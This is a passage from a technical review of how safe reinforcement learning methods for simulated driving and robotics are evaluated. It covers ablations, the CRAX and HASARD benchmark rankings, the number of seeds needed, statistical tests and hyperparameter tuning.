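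The comparison doesn't show why the baselines differ so much. The starting value of λ is an unlikely reason, since the first update alone moves λ by about 0.035. The number of PPO updates and the choice of seeds are more plausible reasons, but they changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

### A multiplier term too small to matter

The negative score was supposed to make the multiplier respond to danger before a collision. On FormulaOne-L2 the score averaged 0.624, so the new term was 0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5), or about 0.001. This has the same effect as lowering the cost limit from 25 to 24.999. Across 8,572 epochs from 189 training runs, the term never exceeded 0.005, while the median gap between the cost and the limit was 15.2.

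Tetteh and Fleming used the training logs to recalculate every multiplier update without the term. Removing it changed λ by at most 0.00036 in any run. This calculation keeps the recorded costs fixed, so it measures only the term's direct effect. They also compared policies trained with and without the term. The average final cost was 40.2 with it and 40.7 without it.

A larger weight would not have produced an early warning, because the term averages the danger score over whole episodes, which discards timing even if the collision predictor is perfect. If a car's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 just before a crash, the average is the same as if it had risen just afterwards.

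Averaging could still have hidden a warning in the individual scores. To find out, Tetteh and Fleming looked at time steps when the car was touching nothing and checked whether the scores were higher when a collision followed within 1 to 40 steps (up to 1.6 seconds). They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a random step before a collision has a higher score than a random step with no collision ahead. A useless signal has an AUC of 0.5. All 96 results for the CLIP signals were between 0.149 and 0.497. Counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, at 0.512 to 0.614, because collisions tended to happen later. The negative score, which was meant to indicate danger, was on average lower before a collision.

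This means these scores cannot serve as a useful warning on FormulaOne-L2. Tetteh and Fleming did not run the test on MetaDrive, where they found their best safety result.

Removing the confidence weighting had a less clear effect. The average final training cost was 30.5 with the weighting and 40.2 without it, but the weighting lowered the cost for two seeds and nearly doubled it for the third. In tests of the same policies without exploration, the averages were closer, at 36.8 with the weighting and 39.6 without it. Three seeds per version are too few to tell whether the weighting helped.

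### Better in dense traffic, worse in light traffic

MetaDrive is a driving simulator that generates roads and traffic. Tetteh and Fleming compared the full method with PPO-Lagrangian in three settings: Easy (3 road blocks, traffic density 0.1), Medium (5 blocks, 0.2) and Hard (7 blocks, 0.35). They also ran a second set of training runs with the full method to test another way of setting the confidence weighting, but that change was never applied, so the second set repeats the first. The table gives catastrophe rates, here the share of episodes with a cost above 100, followed by the number of training runs.

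| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | Full method | Full method, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% (3) | 32.7% (3) | 25.2% (5) |
| Medium | 26.0% (5) | 28.0% (5) | 21.2% (5) |
| Hard | 31.6% (10) | 19.4% (10) | 27.6% (5) |

On Hard, the full method reduced the catastrophe rate by 12.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 21.8. It did better than PPO-Lagrangian on nine of the ten seeds. On Easy, it more than doubled the catastrophe rate and did worse on all three seeds. Tetteh and Fleming did not find the cause of the increase. The three settings differ in both traffic density and map size, so the results don't show that the method works better because traffic is denser.

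The repeated runs make the size of these effects uncertain. Their results differ from the first set's by 7 to 8 points in each setting, and by 11.5 points on the four Hard seeds that both sets share. With the repeated runs alone, the reduction on Hard would be only 4 points, and the small increase on Medium would become a reduction of almost 5. Combining all 15 Hard runs gives a catastrophe rate of 22.1%, 9.5 points below PPO-Lagrangian's. An improvement on Hard therefore seems likely, but 12.2 points may overstate it.

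Some of the improvement may also have come from cars that hardly drove. In the original Hard runs, 28.6% of the full method's episodes had zero cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Without these episodes, the catastrophe rate is 27.2% for the full method and 33.3% for PPO-Lagrangian, so the gap shrinks from 12.2 points to about 6. The adjustment is rough because nobody knows how often the inactive cars would have crashed if they had driven normally.

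The full method's higher average return on Hard, −468 compared with −653, is weak evidence that it drove better. Across 36 MetaDrive runs, average return and average cost had a correlation of −0.995, so they measured almost the same thing. Staying still would also raise an average return of −653, because a car that doesn't move earns about 0.

The full method had fewer catastrophes than PPO-Lagrangian on Hard, but neither method satisfied the constraint. The average episode cost was 105 for the full method and 150 for PPO-Lagrangian, against a limit of 25.

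The multiplier term was as negligible here as on FormulaOne, so the main difference between the two methods was the reward bonus. It is less clear that the content of the images mattered. In sample videos from Hard, the typical confidence was between 0.90 and 0.98, so the weighting barely reduced the bonus in most frames. Tetteh and Fleming also tried two other sets of descriptions, one of which contrasted a car driving safely with a car in an unsafe situation. With these sets, the catastrophe rates on Hard were 22.2% and 20.4%, close to the original 19.4%.

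These results are consistent with a bonus that added nearly the same reward at every step. MetaDrive episodes can end before the 1,000-step maximum, so such a bonus could encourage a car to make them last longer, perhaps by driving less. This explanation is speculative, and it doesn't account for the increase in catastrophes on Easy. Training with a fixed bonus of the same average size, and no images, would test it directly.

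### Five checks and their limits

Reporting task progress, such as laps, goals or distance, alongside cost shows when a car is safe because it is idle. Safety Gym's four-legged robot similarly kept its cost low by not walking. Ji and colleagues report a similar result on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a four-legged robot walks to goals among hazards. All eight constrained methods they compared met the cost limit, but none earned even 1% of unconstrained PPO's return.

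Measuring progress doesn't tell us how safe an inactive car would be if it drove further. Low progress also doesn't always come with few constraint violations. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026), the two baseline methods reached the goal less often than the new method and entered unsafe states more often, so a trade-off between safety and progress can't explain their results.

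Unshaped return is the finished policy's return on the original task, without any bonus added during training. It does not show whether the bonus helped the policy learn, because that requires a comparison with a second policy trained without the bonus. The original reward can also be a poor measure of the task. On MetaDrive, for example, the reward added little information beyond the cost.

The baseline should have the same number of updates, starting multiplier, training budget and, where possible, seeds as the new method. Otherwise, the effect of different settings could be mistaken for an effect of the new component. But the same settings can suit one method better than another, so a matched baseline can still be badly tuned.

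Removing one component at a time is the most direct test of what each contributes. A related test keeps one component fixed and varies the rest. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), a policy can choose only among controllers designed to keep the system safe. Four policies, ranging from a trained one to one that chose at random, had returns from −1,873 to −2,353, but the largest tilt was almost the same for all four, between 18 and 19 degrees. This is good evidence that the set of controllers, not the policy's skill, kept the system stable. The comparison does not show how far the system would have tilted without the restriction.

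Removing a component usually means training a new policy, so chance differences between runs can hide a small effect, as with the confidence weighting. Removing components one at a time can also hide the effect of components that do the same job. If a racing car has both a heavy collision penalty and a filter, removing either one may change nothing because the other still prevents the crashes, and someone could wrongly conclude that neither was needed.

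**Fixed evaluation scenarios.** In an earlier MetaDrive evaluation, Tetteh and Fleming ran several episodes in the same simulator, whose state carried over from one episode to the next. The traffic varied randomly even when the road was the same. The full method reduced the catastrophe rate on Medium from 41.0% to 26.0% and made almost no difference on Hard. In the final evaluation, it produced no improvement on Medium and a large one on Hard. The two evaluations also used different trained policies and numbers of episodes, so the traffic may not explain the change.

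The final evaluation used fixed traffic and a new simulator for every episode, and five episodes gave identical results when repeated. This removes one source of chance but not the differences between training runs. The 11.5-point gap between repeated runs on Hard appeared even with fixed scenarios.

Fixed test scenarios may also be ones the policy saw in training. Tetteh and Fleming numbered their test scenarios from 10,000, but the evaluation code mapped them back into the pool of 10,000 training scenarios. The results therefore apply only to the kind of scenarios used in training. MetaDrive's *RL Environments* describes how to train on one set of scenarios and test on a separate one, which would measure how well the policies handle unfamiliar roads.

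### Why the whole system still needs a test

Comparing complete systems is still worthwhile despite these problems, because the complete system is what would drive the car, and its parts can behave differently together than they do alone. For example, SafeSAC's filter worked well with a slow driver but failed once the policy had learned to drive faster.

Tetteh and Fleming's results show a similar interaction. The average multiplier at the end of training was 0.66 with the confidence weighting and 1.26 without it, even though the weighting does not appear in the multiplier's formula. Examining the weighting alone would not have revealed this effect, because it was indirect. The weighting changed the reward, which changed how the cars drove, and the resulting change in their costs moved the multiplier.

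A component can also pass its own test without improving the system. On 25,000 recorded frames from FormulaOne-L2, a version of the confidence signal distinguished frames with a collision from other frames fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78. Tetteh and Fleming had adjusted the signal on the same frames, so this result looks better than it would on new frames. In the comparison of complete policies, however, the weighting showed no clear benefit.

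Testing the finished policy can correct a misleading training curve. On a Bullet-Safety-Gym task in which a car drives to a goal among hazards, the full method had a much lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian at the end of the longer training runs (25.6 compared with 43.0). When Tetteh and Fleming tested the finished policies without exploration, the catastrophe rates were 11.3% for the full method and 12.5% for PPO-Lagrangian, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

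A team that is only choosing between two finished cars may not need to know why one is safer, provided the test measures progress and resembles the conditions in which the car will drive. The reason matters when the team wants to change something. For example, if the full method's advantage on Hard came mostly from inactive cars, rewarding those cars for finishing their routes could remove that advantage.

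## How many runs and how much tuning a fair comparison needs

Tetteh and Fleming's conclusions changed with the baseline's settings and, on MetaDrive, from one set of training runs to the next. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much tuning and how many runs a comparison needs. The benchmark simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor, but it has no racing or multi-agent tasks. Its lessons extend to those tasks only by inference, because racing and multi-robot studies train the same kinds of algorithm, which also start from random networks and explore at random.

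### One set of results, several rankings

CRAX has eight tasks, including driving a simple robot to goals (Point Goal), pushing a block to a goal (Point Push) and walking with some feet off the floor (Spider Lift). Each task has three difficulty levels, which makes 24 environments. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods and unconstrained PPO for 500 million steps in each environment, usually with ten seeds. They called a method safe in an environment if its final policies had an average episode cost below d = 25. A method wins an environment if it has the highest return among the methods that are safe there.

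| Method | How it handles cost | Wins | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty weight while cost is above the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Constrains cost and penalises large policy changes | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Raises reward if cost is within the limit, otherwise lowers cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
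| PPO-Cost | Subtracts cost from reward at a fixed weight | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | Tells the policy how much of its cost budget is left | 1 | 25% |

P3O has the most wins, but PPO-Lagrangian ranks first for safety. PPO-Lagrangian was unsafe in only one environment, where its cost was 25.3, but its reward often rose slowly. On the hardest level of Point Goal, both algorithms were safe, but PPO-Lagrangian's return was 7.0, compared with 56.0 for P3O.

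Counting wins ignores the size of the lead. P3O won the hardest level of Spider Lift with a return of 0.1, where the other safe methods scored 0.0. Unconstrained PPO earned 15.6 there by exceeding the cost limit. PPO's two wins came in environments where a policy could ignore cost and still keep it below 25.

Many of the costs are so close to the limit that scoring the same results with a pass mark of 25.5 instead of 25 changes the winner in three of the 24 environments. CRPO goes from three wins to five, FOCOPS drops from six to five, and PPO-Lagrangian drops from two to one. P3O stays at eight.

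The methods also rank differently when judged by their behaviour during training. Among four methods that Tomilin and colleagues compared on the easiest levels, P3O earned reward earliest on average but also tended to exceed the cost limit most. On a task where a humanoid robot must run below a speed limit, P3O's cost averaged more than 25 above the cost limit throughout training, although it finished at 19.3.

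### What each extra seed adds

To find out how many seeds they needed, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for the final score and expressed its half-width as a percentage of the mean. Averaged over methods, tasks, and both return and cost, the half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. A mean return of 100 would have an interval of about 60 to 140 with three seeds and 78 to 122 with five.

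The usual formula for such an interval explains why the first few seeds help so much:

half-width = t × s / √n

Here n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation across runs, and t is a factor that allows for the uncertainty in s. With few runs, t is large because s is hard to estimate.

| Runs | t | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 s |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 s |
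| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 s |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 s |

Two more runs halve the interval if a study has three, but a study with five needs eight more to halve it again.

In the multi-robot results, CA-MAMBA's cost on the two-agent Ant at 800,000 steps averaged 82.9, with a standard deviation of 72 across three runs. The formula gives a half-width of 2.48 × 72, or about 179, so the interval includes averages below the limit of 25. The interval is crude, because it also includes negative costs, which are impossible, but three runs this variable are too few to show that the true average exceeds the limit.

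A narrow interval from three runs can also be misleading. Tomilin and colleagues found narrower intervals with three runs than with 20 on Point Push and the robot-arm task Reacher Reach, because the first three runs happened to have similar results. Suppose three runs have returns of 50, 51 and 52, which give an interval of 48.5 to 53.5. If a fourth run fails to learn and has a return of 10, the interval widens to roughly 8 to 73. If one training run in five fails like this, a set of three runs will include no failures 51% of the time, compared with 11% for a set of ten.

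The number of seeds needed depends on the task. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% of the mean on Point Goal but about 30% on Point Push and Spider Lift, where runs sometimes failed to learn a useful policy. Racing tasks may be more like Point Push and Spider Lift, since a car that never learns to take one corner can lose most of its return.

### Test episodes cannot replace training runs

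Extra test episodes don't make up for having few training seeds. Testing a finished policy for another 1,000 episodes takes much less compute than training a new one, but it only measures the same policy more precisely, without showing what another training run would have produced.

If training runs have a standard deviation of σ_run and the episodes of one policy have a standard deviation of σ_ep, the uncertainty of an average over n runs with m episodes each is:

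standard error = √(σ_run²/n + σ_ep²/(n × m))

More test episodes per run shrink only the second term. With σ_run = 10 and σ_ep = 30, three runs tested for 20 episodes each give a standard error of 7.0. Testing them for 1,000 episodes each lowers it only to 5.8. Ten runs tested for 20 episodes each give a standard error of 3.8, with 200 test episodes in total instead of 3,000.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five training runs on a simulated running robot, scoring each run by its average over 100 test episodes. Both sets came from the same algorithm with the same code, but a standard test found a significant difference between them (p = 0.031). A false alarm like this should happen about one time in 20 even when the test works properly, and averaging over many episodes did not prevent it.

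*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two kinds of uncertainty separately. Its confidence intervals cover only the choice of test tasks, and separate columns give the result for each of the three training seeds. The columns show, for example, that one method had a lower cost than another in all three seeds on two of the tasks, but in only two of the three seeds on the others.

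### Three runs against three

A permutation test is a simple way to check whether a difference between two methods could be due to chance. Suppose a new method has episode costs of 10, 14 and 18 in three runs, and a baseline has costs of 22, 25 and 31. If the methods were really equivalent, any three of these six costs could equally well have belonged to the new method. The number of ways to choose three from six is:

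6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

Only one of the 20 ways to pick three of the six runs gives the new method the three lowest costs, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With three runs per method, it can't be smaller, however large the gap in costs. A two-sided test, which also counts the opposite result, can't go below 0.10. The smallest one-sided p-value is 1/70 with four runs per method and 1/252 with five.

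Studies usually make several comparisons, which worsens the problem. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) describes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For a new method tested against six baselines, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0083. No result could meet that threshold with four runs per method, and with five the results would have to be almost perfectly separated.

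The 2019 guide advises against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per method, because they gave too many false positives in simulations with small samples. It recommends Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming that both methods' scores have the same variance. The table shows how often this test detected a real difference in simulations with normally distributed scores. Differences are given in standard deviations of the scores across runs.

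| Runs per method | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1 | Difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | – |

With three runs, the test would usually miss even a difference of two standard deviations. A finding of "no significant difference" in cost is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally safe.

Costs may need more runs than returns because costs are often skewed, with most runs near the limit and a few far above it. Colas and colleagues found that when at least one method had skewed scores, t-tests could give false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5%, even with many runs. They suggest a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.01, when the shape of the distribution is in doubt.

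### Tuning can reverse a ranking

Running enough seeds can show that one method beat another with the chosen settings, but different settings may give a different winner. CRAX's main comparison uses default settings that other researchers had tuned for robots without safety constraints. Tomilin and colleagues then varied one setting at a time, using three seeds, on the easiest levels of three tasks.

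With PPO's clip setting at 0.3, there is no further incentive to make a good action more likely once its probability has risen by 30%. These are the returns on Point Push after 300 million steps, followed by the costs:

| Method | Clip 0.3 (default) | Clip 0.2 | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 / 24.6 | 74.7 / 25.1 | 81.2 / 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 / 25.2 | 75.3 / 24.9 | 81.4 / 25.1 |
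| P3O | 34.0 / 25.3 | 66.7 / 25.4 | 82.1 / 25.9 |
| FOCOPS (no clip) | 50.3 / 24.2 | – | – |

With the default setting, FOCOPS has by far the highest return. When the clip is lowered to 0.1, the other three methods all have much higher returns than FOCOPS, but PPO-PID and P3O slightly exceed the limit, so only PPO-Lagrangian could win under CRAX's rule. Three seeds are few, but chance is an unlikely explanation because all three methods improved by a similar amount. Point Push accounts for three of FOCOPS's six wins in the main comparison, so some of its success there may come from the default clip setting.

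A fair comparison requires giving FOCOPS the same tuning. In separate runs of 500 million steps, reducing its penalty on policy changes raised its return on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2, with a cost of 24.0. PPO-Lagrangian with the lower clip still did better in fewer steps, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 81 and 50.

The same change in settings can help one method and harm another, so giving every method identical settings doesn't make a comparison fair. The entropy coefficient controls how strongly training rewards randomness in the policy. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 increased the returns of the three PPO-based methods on Point Push to between 70 and 75, but cut FOCOPS's return from 50.3 to 29.3.

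*GUARD* makes a common compromise by using the same learning rate, network size and limit on policy changes for every method, and tuning only the settings specific to each one, such as the multiplier's step size. In CRAX, the shared settings usually affected return much more than the safety-specific ones. If that also holds for GUARD's algorithms, its tuning left out the settings that affect return most. GUARD also sets the cost target to zero for every safe method, so its rankings measure something different from CRAX's.

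Costs changed much less than returns in the CRAX sweeps. The costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit on Point Goal and Point Push with nearly every setting. This makes sense for methods that keep correcting their policies towards a fixed cost. PPO-Sauté was far more sensitive. On Point Goal, changing the discount on its safety budget from 0.95 to 0.999 lowered its cost from 99.8 to 0.2 and its return from 36.9 to −0.6.

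Sweeps with three seeds are also noisy. In the main comparison, PPO-Sauté's only win was on the easiest level of Reacher Reach, with a return of 176.6. In the sweep, its return on that task was 24.8 with the same listed settings and number of steps. P3O's return on the task was 98.6 in the main comparison and 31.4 in the sweep. These gaps could be due to chance differences between runs or to some other difference between the two experiments.

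Noise also makes the best setting in a sweep look better than it is. Suppose ten settings are equally good and single runs have a standard deviation of 10. With three runs per setting, the highest of the ten means will be about 9 points too high on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by using one set of runs to choose the setting and new runs to measure its performance. They should also give each method a similar number of tuning runs, since a method with 50 tries has a better chance of finding a good setting than a baseline with one.

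### Changing the cost limit

Testing at a single cost limit shows only one point on the trade-off between return and safety. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Its cost followed the limit on every task, but tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than loosening it to 35 increased it.

The other methods were not retested, so it is unclear whether P3O would still have the most wins at 15. The result shows that a method's return can fall a lot when its target cost is slightly lower than that of the other methods. A racing study that compares cars at one limit could therefore make an algorithm look worse only because its setting is more cautious.

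The multiplier's step size can matter as much as the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) varied both for a Lagrangian baseline, with three seeds per combination. At one limit, average returns were 0.607, 0.405, 0.203 and 0 as the step size rose from 0.01 to 0.15. These averages and their standard errors are consistent with three, two, one and none of the three runs succeeding, each success having a return of about 0.607. If so, no run had a return near 0.405 or 0.203. Someone who tried only the largest step size would have concluded that the baseline couldn't do the task.

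### A different winner in HASARD

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) found a different winner in *HASARD*, an earlier benchmark with the same lead author. They tested six methods on tasks built with the video game Doom, such as collecting items without falling into lava. They also trained for 500 million steps, with five seeds. They judged PPO-PID the most effective because it met the limits consistently and most often had the best results, whereas in CRAX it won only one of 24 environments.

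The strict pass mark plausibly explains part of the difference, since PPO-PID was unsafe in five CRAX environments but never by more than 1.5. It can't explain all of it, because PPO-PID's returns were often low even where it was safe. HASARD also did not include FOCOPS or CRPO, which took nine wins in CRAX, but this doesn't explain the difference, because PPO-PID still wins only two CRAX environments when they are removed, while P3O wins 11.

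Another difference is that HASARD's policies receive only camera images and choose from a simplified list of actions, while CRAX's main tests use sensor readings and continuous control. HASARD also has a separate cost limit for each task. Tomilin and colleagues trained some methods from images in CRAX, but not PPO-PID, so the results can't show whether image input gives it an advantage. The two benchmarks also use different software and default settings, and the clip result shows how much such settings can matter. Neither ranking is enough for a racing team to choose between PPO-PID and P3O without testing both on its own task.

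The benchmarks agree more on the effect of the cost limit. In HASARD, PPO-Lagrangian again kept to the limit when it was raised or lowered, but stricter limits reduced its return, in some tasks disproportionately.

### Why racing and multi-robot studies use few seeds

Computing time is a major limit on how many runs a comparison can include. CRAX's main comparison trains eight methods in 24 environments with ten seeds each, for a total of 1,920 runs. Tomilin and colleagues report that their full evaluation took two weeks on one H100 graphics processor, and estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. On three tasks shared by both benchmarks, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, and CRAX was 25 to 180 times faster.

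At Safety-Gymnasium's speeds, 500 million steps of its FormulaOne task would take 7 to 46 hours. Ten seeds of one method, run one after another, would take 3 to 19 days, before any tuning. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), which tests another image-based warning signal on FormulaOne, used three training seeds for its main results and only one for its sweep of settings, "for compute efficiency". The sweep suggested that the default settings were close to the best, but one seed per setting is not enough to tell a good setting from a lucky run.

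Multi-robot methods can be even slower. CA-MAMBA took 4.5 hours per run on HalfCheetah. At that rate, testing it with ten seeds on three tasks at four cost limits would take 120 runs, or about 22 days on one machine. Shmueli and Shperberg used three seeds instead.

Faster simulators would help, but researchers can't simply move every racing task to CRAX. Its physics engine does not yet support some kinds of collision between solid objects, which a race with contact might need. The speedup also depends on the algorithm. On Reacher Reach, a full run took 13 minutes with PPO and 41 minutes with SAC, which many of the racing methods build on.

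With a fixed budget of thirty training runs, a team could compare ten versions of a racing policy with three seeds each, or three versions with ten seeds each. The first plan is reasonable for finding promising ideas. The second is much better for showing that one version is safer, because it detects a difference of two standard deviations between a pair of versions 99% of the time, compared with 37% for the first.
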